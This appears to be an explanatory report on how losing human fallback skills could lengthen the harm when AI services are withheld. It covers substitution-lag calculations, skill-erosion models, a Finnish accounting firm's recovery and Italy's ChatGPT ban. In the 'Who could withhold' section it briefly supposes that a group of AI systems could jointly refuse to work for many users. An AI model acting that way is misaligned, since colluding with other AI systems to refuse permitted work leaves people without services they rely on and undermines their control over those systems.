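# How the loss of human fallback capacity could lengthen the effects of AI services being withheld

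## What is AI withholding, and what decides how long it hurts?

AI withholding means deliberately cutting off AI services to people or organisations that rely on them, whoever does it. The harm depends on what the AI was doing and how long users need to get that work done another way. That could take anywhere from minutes to years, and much depends on how much of their ability to do the work without the service they kept while it was running.

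An insurer might settle most of its small claims with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. When a customer uploads a vet's invoice, one agent reads it, another compares it with the policy, and a third looks for signs of fraud. The insurer pays the claim the same afternoon. If the company that supplies the model cuts off the insurer's access overnight, claims will keep arriving the next morning with nothing to process them.

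This insurer is invented, but the arrangement is close to existing practice. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the insurer's German pet claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, with simple claims paid within a few hours. In Australia, Allianz has used seven AI agents since July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. One agent plans the work, and others check the cover, the weather, possible fraud and the amount due. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports that the process takes under five minutes from filing to the final human review.

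The invented insurer needs to restore minimum service, the lowest level of output at which an organisation or sector still does what others depend on it for, even if claims take longer than five minutes. That might mean paying a family with a flooded house this week and everybody else within a month. The substitution lag is the time from the loss of the AI service until minimum service is restored by other means. Each way of restoring the work is a fallback route, and the insurer has four to consider: another AI provider, a model run on its own machines, the software it used before, and people. Suppose that 1,000 claims arrive each day, minimum service means settling 600 of them, and the remaining staff can manage 250. The insurer is then 350 claims a day short of minimum service, and the lag depends on how soon the quickest adequate route, or mix of routes, can fill that gap.

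British financial regulators already require something similar. Firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest or most extensive disruption the firm could tolerate. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, objects that a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime misses a typical AI failure, in which the system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. The objection also applies to minimum service, which a replacement model has not restored if it pays claims quickly but pays the wrong ones.

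### Why the first weeks favour the supplier

The morning after the cut-off, the insurer has the same staff, software and contracts as the day before. Within a year, it could sign with another provider, hire claims handlers or rebuild an old rules-based system. Economists describe this difference using the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price that caused it. Short-run elasticity measures the response before buyers can change their equipment, staff and contracts, and long-run elasticity measures it after they have had time to do so.

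Suppose a supplier of AI services raises its price by 10%. With a short-run elasticity of −0.2, customers buy 2% less and the supplier's revenue rises by about 8%. With a long-run elasticity of −1.5, they buy 15% less and revenue falls by 6.5%. Withholding changes the quantity instead of the price. If the supplier removes 10% of the service, the price that buyers would pay to get a little of it back rises by roughly 50% in the short run (10 divided by 0.2) and by less than 7% in the long run (10 divided by 1.5). A supplier can therefore extract the most from its customers before they have had time to adjust. This also holds for a complete cut-off, but the percentages don't, because they come from rules of thumb for small changes.

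The pressure from a cut-off sometimes takes time to build. An insurer's customers can wait a day for a vet's bill to be reimbursed, so the first hours may do little harm. The pressure may then grow with the backlog until substitution starts to relieve it. A hospital or a payments system would tolerate much less delay.

International trade can be slow to adjust even where alternatives exist. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) studied changes in the tariffs that countries apply to most of their trading partners in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*. They found an elasticity of −0.76 in the short run and about −2 in the long run, which takes 7 to 10 years to reach. They also inferred that the costs of adjusting exports rise steeply with the size of the adjustment. The 7 to 10 years measure how long trade takes to settle fully into a new pattern. A substitution lag may be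 much shorter, because it ends as soon as minimum service is back.

Petrol is the textbook case, but the evidence is less clear. Hughes, Knittel and Sperling, in *Evidence of a Shift in the Short-Run Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand*, compared two periods of high prices in the United States. They estimated the short-run elasticity at between −0.21 and −0.34 for 1975–1980, but only between −0.034 and −0.077 for 2001–2006. If they are right, a population's ability to respond quickly can shrink over a few decades as habits and surroundings change, which is also the worry about AI. However, the Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, reports that recent estimates are 5 to 25 times larger than the traditional ones. One set, from −0.27 to −0.35, is close to the Hughes estimate for the 1970s, so some of the apparent decline may come from the method. By contrast, a meta-analysis described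 in Knowledge Problem's *Demand for Gasoline is More Price-inelastic Than Commonly Thought* finds that the average published elasticity is about twice as large as it should be, because journals rarely publish insignificant results. That bias affects both short-run and long-run estimates, so the gap between them remains after correcting for it.

Part of the gap comes from what other firms do. In a presentation on energy demand for the US Energy Information Administration, Lin Lawell mentions that manufacturers may in time make alternative vehicles better and cheaper. She also advises forecasters to ask whether a price change will last, even in short-term forecasts. Expected duration matters in a cut-off too, because an insurer that expects its access back in a fortnight will let the queue grow instead of hiring.

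### Who could withhold

A company can withhold AI services for commercial or legal reasons. OpenAI has decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX recently acquired. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that it had no confidence in SpaceX's ability to comply with its service agreements, according to *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026). When one company withholds its services, customers still have every fallback, and the obvious one is to switch to a competitor.

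A government can order a company to withhold an AI service. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Its other models kept running. New sessions in Anthropic's products moved to another Claude model, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error, as am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reported. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 had been on the market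 for three days when it was switched off, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it, and the episode is little evidence of what would happen if a long-established service were withheld.

The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Ghaffary and Eastland also report that in the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its new model under pressure from the same administration. If a government stops a single model or company, other providers remain. If it stops all the providers under its jurisdiction, customers are left with foreign providers, models they already run themselves, older software and people.

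The third possible withholder is a group of AI systems that jointly refuse to work for many users. Whether they could do so is an open question. The nearest treatment is *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which covers many kinds of failure and notes that institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure may lose them at the same time. It adds that delegating work to AI does not in itself remove people's options for replacing the AI. In a joint refusal, switching to another provider or a self-hosted model would help only if the new systems were not taking part, so the dependable fallbacks would be older software and people.

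Accidental outages do not belong on this list. 24 Канал's *Слідом за Microsoft збої почалися у Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an outage that kept Claude users in many countries from logging in, shortly after Microsoft's office services had failed. No link between the two failures was known at the time of writing. Nobody chose the Claude outage, and the supplier had every reason to end it quickly. Outages are still useful evidence about withholding because they show which work stops and who notices. They show much less about the substitution lag, because most users wait for the repair and an outage normally ends before anyone has had to finish building a substitute.

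### Four things that may lengthen the lag

The human route depends on human fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, procedures and equipment needed to do AI's current work without it. This capacity can decline while the AI runs well, and the daily figures may not show the decline.

People may still be on the staff but have lost the ability to do a task unaided because a machine now does it. This is called deskilling. In the Australian claims system, according to Allianz, a claims professional makes every payout decision, which keeps experienced people on the staff. But that person decides from a summary written by an AI agent, after other agents have checked the cover, the weather and the risk of fraud. Someone who has approved summaries for five years may be good at that and still be unable to do the earlier steps alone, at speed and with a thousand claims waiting.

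Alternatively, the people who did the work may have left. Those who could return and be competent after a short refresher form a recall pool, which shrinks as they retire, move away or forget. Once the pool is empty, the organisation has to train newcomers, and its recovery is limited by training throughput, the number of competent workers that the available trainers can produce in a given time. Three trainers who can each bring on five people a quarter need a year to produce sixty, even if the insurer offers more money.

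Skilled people also need forms, telephone lines, case files that a person can read, and rules about who may approve what. Shelby gives the example of a payments firm that replaces its rules-based system for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then decommissions the old system. The firm may still list a fallback, but Shelby calls it "fictional" and classes the dependency as irreducible, meaning that the service stops if the AI is withdrawn. He calls a dependency "degradable" if the service can switch to a reduced or manual process in tolerable time, and "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over. A firm's dependency can move from one class to another without anyone deciding that it should. For example, Shelby describes a company that uses an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a staffed contact centre as a fallback, then weakens that fallback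 by cutting the contact centre to save money. His remedy is to exercise the fallback. One way is an AI-off drill, in which an organisation works for a set time without its AI services.

The fourth factor, dependence on a few providers, determines whether an organisation needs to fall back on people. If one provider of ten withdraws, most customers can switch to another. Switching does not help in correlated withholding, which is the loss of several AI providers at once. A company cannot judge this risk well by counting its suppliers because, as Shelby points out, a few firms supply the leading models, even fewer supply the infrastructure underneath, and AI often comes inside products bought for other purposes. Two software vendors may be renting the same model. An organisation with the necessary machines and staff can avoid relying on the providers by running an open-weight model, whose trained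 parameters are published for others to use.

### The case for expecting a short lag

There is a reasonable argument that this outlook is too gloomy. Economies have often coped with the loss of a supply better than forecasters feared, and the best recent example is Germany's loss of Russian gas. After Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022, some predicted that a cut-off would cause economic collapse. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann recall that their own side of the debate had predicted "substantial but manageable" costs, because households and firms would adapt. The cut-off came that summer. Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from third countries and cut its gas use by 20%. According to Brookings' summary of the findings, its economy still grew by 2% in 2022, with a brief and shallow recession the following winter. The three economists are judging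 their own side's forecast, but those growth figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse.

The comparison supports optimism about some kinds of withholding more than others. Germany could buy substitute gas from other countries. If a single AI company withdraws, the insurer could similarly switch to another provider and might be back at minimum service within weeks. Correlated withholding would be more like the other gas exporters stopping as well. Germany could still have used less gas, but it would have had much less to fall back on. The insurer could likewise reduce its workload by putting aside everything except urgent claims, but it too would have few alternatives.

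The other half of the optimistic argument is that AI is new. In a British survey of financial firms from November 2024, which Shelby cites, about three quarters already used AI, but language models and similar systems made up only around a sixth of the uses, and very few uses were fully autonomous. The survey is nearly two years old and the share has probably risen, but many of the people who did the work before are probably still within reach. Before July 2025, people handled food-spoilage claims in Australia in four days or more by one Allianz account, and around seven by another. If the AI agents stopped tomorrow, a return to that pace would annoy customers but would probably still count as minimum service. Unlike the gas evidence, this argument will weaken with time, because in ten years many of the claims handlers of 2025 will be doing something else.

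## How can the length of the substitution lag be calculated?

An organisation can estimate its substitution lag by listing the tasks it cannot do without, and working out how long each fallback route would take to restore each one. A task comes back when its fastest route is ready. The whole service has to wait for the slowest of its essential tasks. As a formula:

T = max over essential tasks i of [ min over routes r of T(i, r) ]

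T is the lag, and T(i, r) is the time route r takes to bring task i back to its minimum level. If route r doesn't exist for task i, T(i, r) is infinite.

Suppose that the insurer from the previous section has to read each claim, check it against the policy and look for signs of fraud. These are invented times, in weeks:

| Task | Another provider | Self-hosted model | Older software | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
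| Reading the claim | 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Checking the policy | 2 | 8 | none | 6 |
| Checking for fraud | 4 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

If one provider withdraws, the fastest routes take one, two and four weeks, so the lag is four weeks. Correlated withholding removes the "another provider" column, so the fastest routes take two, six and ten weeks, and the lag is ten weeks. If the AI systems refused to work, including the self-hosted model, the lag would be twelve weeks. The fraud check sets the lag in each case, so hiring more people to read claims would not shorten it. The insurer might do better to decide that it can pay small claims without a fraud check for a while, which would take that task off the essential list and cut the ten-week lag to six.

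Scheduling theory has a similar rule. In *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020), a job with an "AND" constraint has to wait for all of its predecessors, so its earliest start is the maximum of their finish times, while a job with an "OR" constraint has to wait for only one, so its earliest start is the minimum. *Makespan Minimization with OR-Precedence Constraints* (2019) defines an "earliest start schedule", in which every job starts as soon as its constraints allow, on an unlimited number of machines. With a limited number of machines, no job can finish earlier than it does in that schedule. Likewise, for an organisation with a limited number of people, the rule gives only the shortest possible lag.

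### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that all the repairs can happen at once. Suppose each of the insurer's three tasks needs an eight-week repair, and one small team of engineers has to do them one after another. The rule gives a lag of eight weeks, but the team will finish in week 24. Road planners face the same problem after an earthquake. *A Stage-wise Decision Framework for Transportation Network Resilience Planning* (2018) limits simultaneous emergency repairs to what the available people and money allow, and assumes that a crew finishes one bridge before starting another. Its target resembles minimum service, since only one path to the emergency services has to be open. Finding the best order of repairs is computationally hard in general, but an insurer with three tasks can compare all six orders by hand.

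The rule can also overestimate the lag, because it assumes that a single route must restore a whole task. The insurer in the previous section was 350 claims a day short of minimum service. If its old software could handle 200 of them from week three, and returning staff could handle 150 from week six, the gap would close in week six, although neither route could close it alone. For a task like this, it is better to add up the daily capacity of all the routes on each date and find the first date on which the total covers the shortfall.

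Even when the lag is calculated correctly, it doesn't measure how much service is available in the meantime. *Resilience-based performance modeling and decision optimization for transportation network* (2018) compares two schedules for repairing damaged bridges that take about the same time. One causes notably smaller economic losses because the network can carry more traffic during the repairs. Similarly, an insurer that settles 500 claims a day for ten weeks is in a much better position than one that settles none, even if both reach 600 on the same day.

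### Two offices

Suppose an office needs 80 trained claims handlers to provide minimum service by hand. Office A has 70 in post and a recall pool of 20 who could be back and competent in six weeks, so its lag is six weeks.

Office B has 10 handlers, no recall pool and no usable written procedures. The ten spend three months rewriting the procedures, and then each trains two people on a nine-month course. After twelve months the office has 30 handlers. Each of those trains two more, and nine months later the office has 90. Its lag is 21 months, or about 91 weeks. Before the cut-off, Office B probably looked better run, because it settled the same claims with 60 fewer handlers.

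Office A is 10 handlers short for six weeks, so it loses 60 handler-weeks of work. Office B is 70 short for twelve months and then 50 short for nine, so it loses about 5,600 handler-weeks. Its lag is 15 times as long as Office A's, but it loses more than 90 times as much work. The estimate for Office B holds only if its handlers can do a full day's work while they teach. If they have to stop handling claims to teach, the office settles none by hand for 21 months, because the only people who can handle claims are also the only ones who can train others.

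Suppose both offices could have a self-hosted model running in eight weeks. Office B's lag would fall from 91 weeks to eight, while Office A's would stay at six because its people could take over before the model was ready. The difference between the offices would shrink from 85 weeks to two, so counting the remaining experts is not enough to predict the lag.

Office B depends heavily on that route, though. If there is a one-in-five chance that the model is unusable, the office's average lag is about 25 weeks, even though the most likely lag is still eight. That average assumes the office starts training people on the first day as a precaution. If it waits eight weeks to see whether the model works and the model fails, the lag is 99 weeks.

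### Training as a growth process

Office B can train more people in each course than in the last, because newly trained handlers help teach the next course. If it starts with N handlers and each trains m others per course, it has N(1 + m)ᵏ handlers after k courses. With m equal to 2, the number triples with each course.

This means the lag depends only weakly on how many people are left. With one handler instead of ten, the office would go from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and 81, and would need 39 months, which is less than double the 21 months it needs with ten. The lag also changes in jumps. An office that starts with anything from 9 to 26 handlers needs two courses and 21 months, while one that starts with 8 has only 72 after two courses and needs a third, which brings the lag to 30 months. An office with no handlers can't start until it finds a teacher somewhere else.

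The assumptions about teaching matter more. Few people are ready to teach a job on the day they qualify in it. If only the original ten teach, the office gains 20 handlers per course instead of tripling its number, and needs 39 months. If new handlers do teach but one trainee in ten drops out, the office has 78 handlers after 21 months, just short of its target. It would probably manage with 78, but if the target were a legal staffing minimum, it would have to wait for another course.

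### Park, Kim and Han's model of skill and delegation

Office B's position was simply given in the example. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to explain how a population gets into such a position, and whether it can get out. Their model has two quantities that change over time. H is human capability, which runs from 0 (nobody can do the work unaided) to 1 (full competence). D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI, which also runs from 0 to 1. Capability changes as follows:

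dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability changes over time t. The first term on the right is learning, and α sets its speed. The factor (1 − D) reduces learning as people delegate more, because they practise less. Learning also depends on existing capability, H, because people build on what they or their teachers already know. The factor (1 − H) slows learning near full competence. ε is a small residual capacity to learn from almost nothing, for example through schools or manuals. The last term is forgetting, which happens at speed β and grows with delegation.

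Delegation follows a second equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to the difference. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of the pressure to do what others do. The factors D and (1 − D) keep delegation between 0 and 1.

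The two equations form a feedback loop. When people delegate more, they practise less and lose skill, so the AI looks better by comparison and they delegate even more. If K is below 1, the model has two stable end states, one with full capability and no delegation, and the other with no capability and full delegation.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, 50 times for each of 50 values of K. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when it was 0.90 and 0.045 when it was 0.95. They placed a critical threshold near 0.85, where capability falls fastest as K rises, and found that it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other parameters.

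The threshold of 0.85 may not apply to real populations. In the model's equations, the state of full capability becomes unstable only when K reaches 1. The lower threshold appears in the simulations and probably depends on their starting conditions, because there are two stable end states and the starting point helps determine which one a population reaches. The simulated people start with an average capability of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks. The threshold would presumably be higher for people who started out more skilled. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. They also estimate K for real systems by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by expert human scores. By this estimate, GPT-4 was at 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold, but an exam score is a poor guide to how much of an insurer's work people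 will delegate.

The second equation also fits workplaces poorly, because the employer often decides how much to delegate. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models that decision. In the model, a firm can keep a worker involved in tasks that the AI does better, which lowers output today but preserves skill for when the AI fails. If workers cannot easily change jobs, the firm does this most for its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If they can, it may favour more skilled workers, who value a job that maintains their skills. A more reliable AI weakens one of the firm's reasons for maintaining the fallback, because the firm is less likely to need it. A firm that judges reliability by past outages would probably keep too little skill to cope with a deliberate withdrawal, because even a supplier with an excellent record can withdraw its service.

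### Is the loss close to irreversible?

Park and colleagues make a much stronger claim about recovery after the AI has gone. They write that recovery from near-zero capability takes a time of the order of 1/(αε), and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. If that were right, the loss from any withdrawal would be more or less permanent after a long enough period of dependence.

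Their own equation does not support this. When the AI is withheld and no other AI takes its place, D is zero. The forgetting term disappears, and the equation has an exact solution. The time needed to get from capability H₀ to capability H₁ is:

t = [1 / (α(1 + ε))] × ln{ [(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀)] / [(H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁)] }

Here ln is the natural logarithm. From zero to 0.5, this comes to about 4.6/α when ε is 0.01, and about 1.4/α when ε is 0.25. Recovery time therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and not in proportion to 1/ε. With α at 0.05, the value that they use as a baseline, the difference is very large:

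| Residual capacity ε | Exact time from 0 to 0.5 | 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |

Learning is very slow at first, but each gain in capability makes the next one faster, just as Office B's first trainees became teachers. Calculating the lag from the initial speed alone would therefore overestimate it. When ε is 0.01, the speed has roughly doubled by the time capability reaches 0.01, which takes about 14 time units. Each further tenfold cut in ε adds about 46 units to the lag.

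In the main text of their paper, Park and colleagues report that recovery takes 28.0 time units when residual capacity (ε) is 0.25 and 77.8 when it is 0.01, so a 25-fold fall in ε makes recovery 2.8 times as long. The exact formula gives almost the same figures, 27.9 and 77.7, if capability starts at 0.01 and recovers to 0.5. But in their supplement, recovery to 0.5 takes about 2,000 units when capability starts at zero and ε is 0.01.

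With the paper's baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, recovery is somewhat faster than the original loss, although the paper describes it as orders of magnitude slower. Full delegation takes 146 time units to bring capability down from 0.8 to 0.01, and getting back to 0.8 takes 105. Recovery is impossible only if H and ε are both exactly zero, meaning that nobody can do the work and there is no way to learn it from anyone or anything. That could happen to a very obscure skill, but it is hard to imagine for claims handling.

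Recovery can still be slow, because the length of a time unit depends on what α describes. Office B triples its handlers every nine months, which corresponds to an α of about 0.12 per month. For an office of 80, an ε of 0.01 equals a little less than one outside expert. With those values, the equation gives a recovery time of about three years from nothing to half capability, while 1/(αε) would give 68 years. Three years without an essential service would still be a disaster for most organisations.

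In the model, required practice without AI shortens the lag even when it is too little to make people resilient. With K at 0.9, capability in the simulations ends at 0.159 if no practice is required, and at 0.305 if people have to do 20% of their tasks without AI. Park and colleagues present this as 92% more capability, but 0.305 is still well below 0.5, which they treat as the level of resilience and which their simulated population reaches only with 40% practice. By the formula, getting back to 0.5 once the AI is gone takes 32 time units from 0.159 and 16 from 0.305, so if the model is roughly right, one day a week without AI would halve the recovery time.

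### A model in which skill returns quickly

Skill also falls with AI use in models with different equations. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that AI assistance replaces a worker's own effort one for one, and finds that more assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards. The models differ much more in their predictions about recovery.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who work unaided close a fixed fraction of their remaining gap to full skill in each unit of time. They therefore improve fastest when their skill is lowest, which is when Park's equation has them improving slowest. Getting from zero to half of full skill takes one half-life, which Frigerio and colleagues put at weeks to months for cognitive skills. The half-lives come from research on how fast skills fade,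 and the model assumes that skills return at the same speed, which seems optimistic for those that took years to learn. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that relearning may get harder after long disuse in some fields.

Frigerio's model, in which recovery is quick at first, may fit handlers from Office A's recall pool, because they once knew the job. Park's model, in which teachers are scarce at the start, may better fit newcomers to Office B, who have to be taught.

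Frigerio and colleagues find a form of lock-in that comes from people's choices while the AI is available. In the simplest version of their model, people switch to AI in large numbers when its benefit rises to about 0.93, and do not switch back until it falls to about 0.33. When the model follows each person's skill separately, these thresholds can move closer together, to 0.96 and 0.79. A complete withdrawal takes the benefit to zero, so this lock-in could not keep people dependent afterwards, though it could explain why they had stopped practising beforehand.

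An average like H can mislead. An average skill of 0.6 could mean that everybody has a skill of 0.6, or that 60% are fully competent and 40% can do almost nothing. If handling a claim alone takes a skill of 0.8, nobody in the first population can do it, while the competent people in the second can start settling claims and training others the morning after the AI service is withheld.

### How well is the model calibrated?

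To estimate the forgetting rate, β, Park and colleagues used studies of students, doctors performing colonoscopies, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. For each group, they calculated β from one measured decline and the time over which it happened. A 21% decline over 12 weeks, for example, gives 0.02 per week. Any single decline will give some value of β, so these calculations cannot show that the model is wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". The figure for pilots is especially rough because it treats 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of capability.

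Their larger test fits the capability equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. The scores come from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and each country's internet adoption stands in for delegation. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. But internet adoption is a very rough measure of how much thinking pupils hand to machines, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. Each round also tests a new group of teenagers, so scores can fall without anyone forgetting anything. The test leaves out the delegation equation, the only one that contains K, so it provides no evidence about the threshold at 0.85.

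The case for Park and colleagues' model over simpler ones is weaker than it looks. Exponential and straight-line models fit the scores more closely, at 96.1% and 98.1%. Park and colleagues prefer their own because it has the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. Their model has 3 parameters and a BIC of 521, the exponential model has 16 and 547, and the straight-line model has 30 and 541. However, their equation also needs a starting level for each of the 15 countries, presumably taken from the data. Counting those levels as parameters would add about 69 to its BIC and make it the worst of the three.

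Newer results allow a rough check of the model. The OECD average in mathematics fell from 472 in 2022 to 463 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*. If the model's time unit is a year, the fitted rates imply a fall of four or five points over those three years, about half the actual fall. The model predicted the direction correctly, but a straight line would have too. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows in the world’s wealthiest countries* notes that the sharp fall in mathematics came after 2018, by which time most of the internet's spread in rich countries had happened.

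The most serious gap in calculating the substitution lag is the value of α. Park and colleagues set it to 1 when they calibrate forgetting and to 0.05 in the simulations, and estimate it at 0.013 from the school scores. If 0.013 is a yearly rate, getting from zero to half capability takes about 350 years, even with the exact formula. If 0.05 is a weekly rate, it takes 92 weeks. None of the four estimates of forgetting includes a measurement of how quickly people recovered, and the school scores come from countries where the internet remained available.

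## What happened when AI or other automation was actually taken away?

The formulas in the previous section need a measured speed of recovery. The best source would be a real withdrawal, but there are few to learn from. The most detailed account comes from a Finnish accounting firm that gave up a piece of automation in 2015 and was still relearning the work about two years later. The largest studies cover Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, when most programmers lost little or no output. Much of the difference is probably because the accountants had relied on their software for years, while the programmers had used ChatGPT for four months at most.

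### An accounting firm that forgot a task

The firm, which researchers call AccComp to protect its identity, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books for other companies. Part of the work is fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of things like buildings and machinery over the years a company uses them. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. A company might write €10,000 off a machine in its accounts, claim only €6,000 of that against tax, and save the other €4,000 for a later year. Someone has to keep track of the €4,000, because such differences build up each year and become hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn the task by doing it.

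*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that took over this task. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program did the rest. It produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form, adapted to changes in the law, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Errors became so rare that the accountants hardly ever heard from tax officials.

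They also stopped checking the program's work. One accountant recalled pasting its suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. Another tended not to pay attention during training on new tax rules, since the software would apply them anyway. The program had a function that explained its calculations, but hardly anyone opened it. AccComp made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but never tested whether the others had learned anything.

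In 2015, managers moved the firm onto a single accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had a chance to say what the new system should do, but they could not list everything the old one did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the planners left out the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax return, which they took for a "luxury feature". The accountant responsible for the rules disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

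Nobody made the allocations by hand, because nobody still on the task knew they were necessary. AccComp kept producing accounts on time, but they were wrong, which is the kind of failure Shelby warns about. Eventually the tax office and some clients asked why the balance sheets did not match. One accountant remembered noticing the missing allocations "only after a year", although the 2018 paper also reports problems after several months and two years of missing allocations.

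The formulas in the previous section assume that repairs begin on the first day, but an organisation can't start fixing a problem until it notices there is one. If AccComp needed a year to notice, its substitution lag was at least a year, however quickly it could then fix the accounts.

### How AccComp recovered

AccComp hired consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without the correction.

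Meanwhile, the accountants relearned the task. They studied the tax rules and the old software's manual, asked colleagues in other departments for advice, and worked through difficult cases together. The old program still opened offline, so they could look up how it had treated long-standing clients. They also copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and worked out the method from the figures. The firm sent them on chamber of commerce courses, with attendance compulsory this time, and had them write manuals for whoever did the work next.

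Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, roughly two years after the firm dropped the software. They do not say when, or whether, the accountants regained their old skill level. Minimum service probably returned sooner, because the consultants could produce correct reports before the accountants could.

The study has weaknesses as a measurement of skill loss. It draws on 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, and only a handful of them had used both the old system and the new one. The researchers were studying automation in general and discovered the lost skills by accident, so nobody had tested the accountants beforehand, and nobody tested them afterwards. One of the accountants who struggled had never done the task by hand, so the software had kept her from learning the skill rather than causing her to lose it. Two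 of the managers still knew the work well, so the firm had not lost all its knowledge, but it had lost enough to file wrong figures for months.

The two papers also differ on how long AccComp used the software. The 2018 paper reports "over a decade" of use, from 2005 to 2015, while the 2023 paper reports seven years, starting in 2008. The 2008 start date is probably right, since the 2023 paper also describes the system the firm used before then. A forgetting rate estimated from this case would be about 40% higher with seven years of use than with ten.

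### What if the supplier had kept the records?

AccComp gave up the software voluntarily, so this was not AI withholding, and the supplier was still happy to sell it consultancy. A supplier that had cut the firm off on purpose, or under government orders, might have refused to help. AccComp would then have lost its fastest way to get correct reports. If the program had run only on the supplier's computers, the firm could also have lost the old client records, the forms its accountants copied, and perhaps the manual.

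Some of the recovery did not depend on the supplier. The tax rules were public, the chamber of commerce's courses were open to anyone, and the two managers could still have taught the task. The general method could still have been relearned, though it would probably have taken somewhat longer.

The clients' histories would have been harder to replace. Even an accountant who understands the rules needs to know how much of each machine's cost a company has already claimed against tax. AccComp might have reconstructed this from old tax returns and the clients' own files, but the work would have been slow, because the same few people who were trying to relearn the task would have had to do it one client at a time.

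A language model would also be harder to reverse-engineer than this accounting software, which followed fixed rules that an accountant could work out from enough examples. An AI agent that judges whether a claim looks fraudulent may not follow any rule that a person could write into a spreadsheet. Its past decisions would still be useful for training new staff if the organisation had kept its own copy.

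Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes a checklist for retiring AI systems that includes keeping records of their decisions. The checklist suits a planned retirement, but in a sudden cut-off it would help only an organisation that had already been saving those records.

Frimpong also argues that workflows and lost skills outlast the systems that caused them. This is plausible, and it fits AccComp, where the firm's routines still assumed that something was making the allocations after the program was gone. But his evidence on lost skills comes from earlier work, including the 2018 AccComp paper, and his own two cases add little. One is an experimental tool that Amazon built to score job applicants and abandoned because it penalised women. Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independently verified account of how the company's recruiters worked afterwards. The other, the Dutch childcare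 benefits scandal, is much better documented, but it concerns families wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm. It does not show whether officials could do the work without the algorithm.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country with almost no notice. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's objections.

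Economists could study the effects because many programmers leave a dated public record of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Three papers compare the change in Italian programmers' activity with the change among programmers in other European countries over the same dates. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

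Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) presented results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* before Italy's ChatGPT ban ended. They followed about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that the output of those in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

The 50% fall was in releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile made a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Their activity did not fall significantly on broader measures, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Some Italian teams may have postponed a release for a few days, but the result doesn't mean that half of the country's programming stopped.

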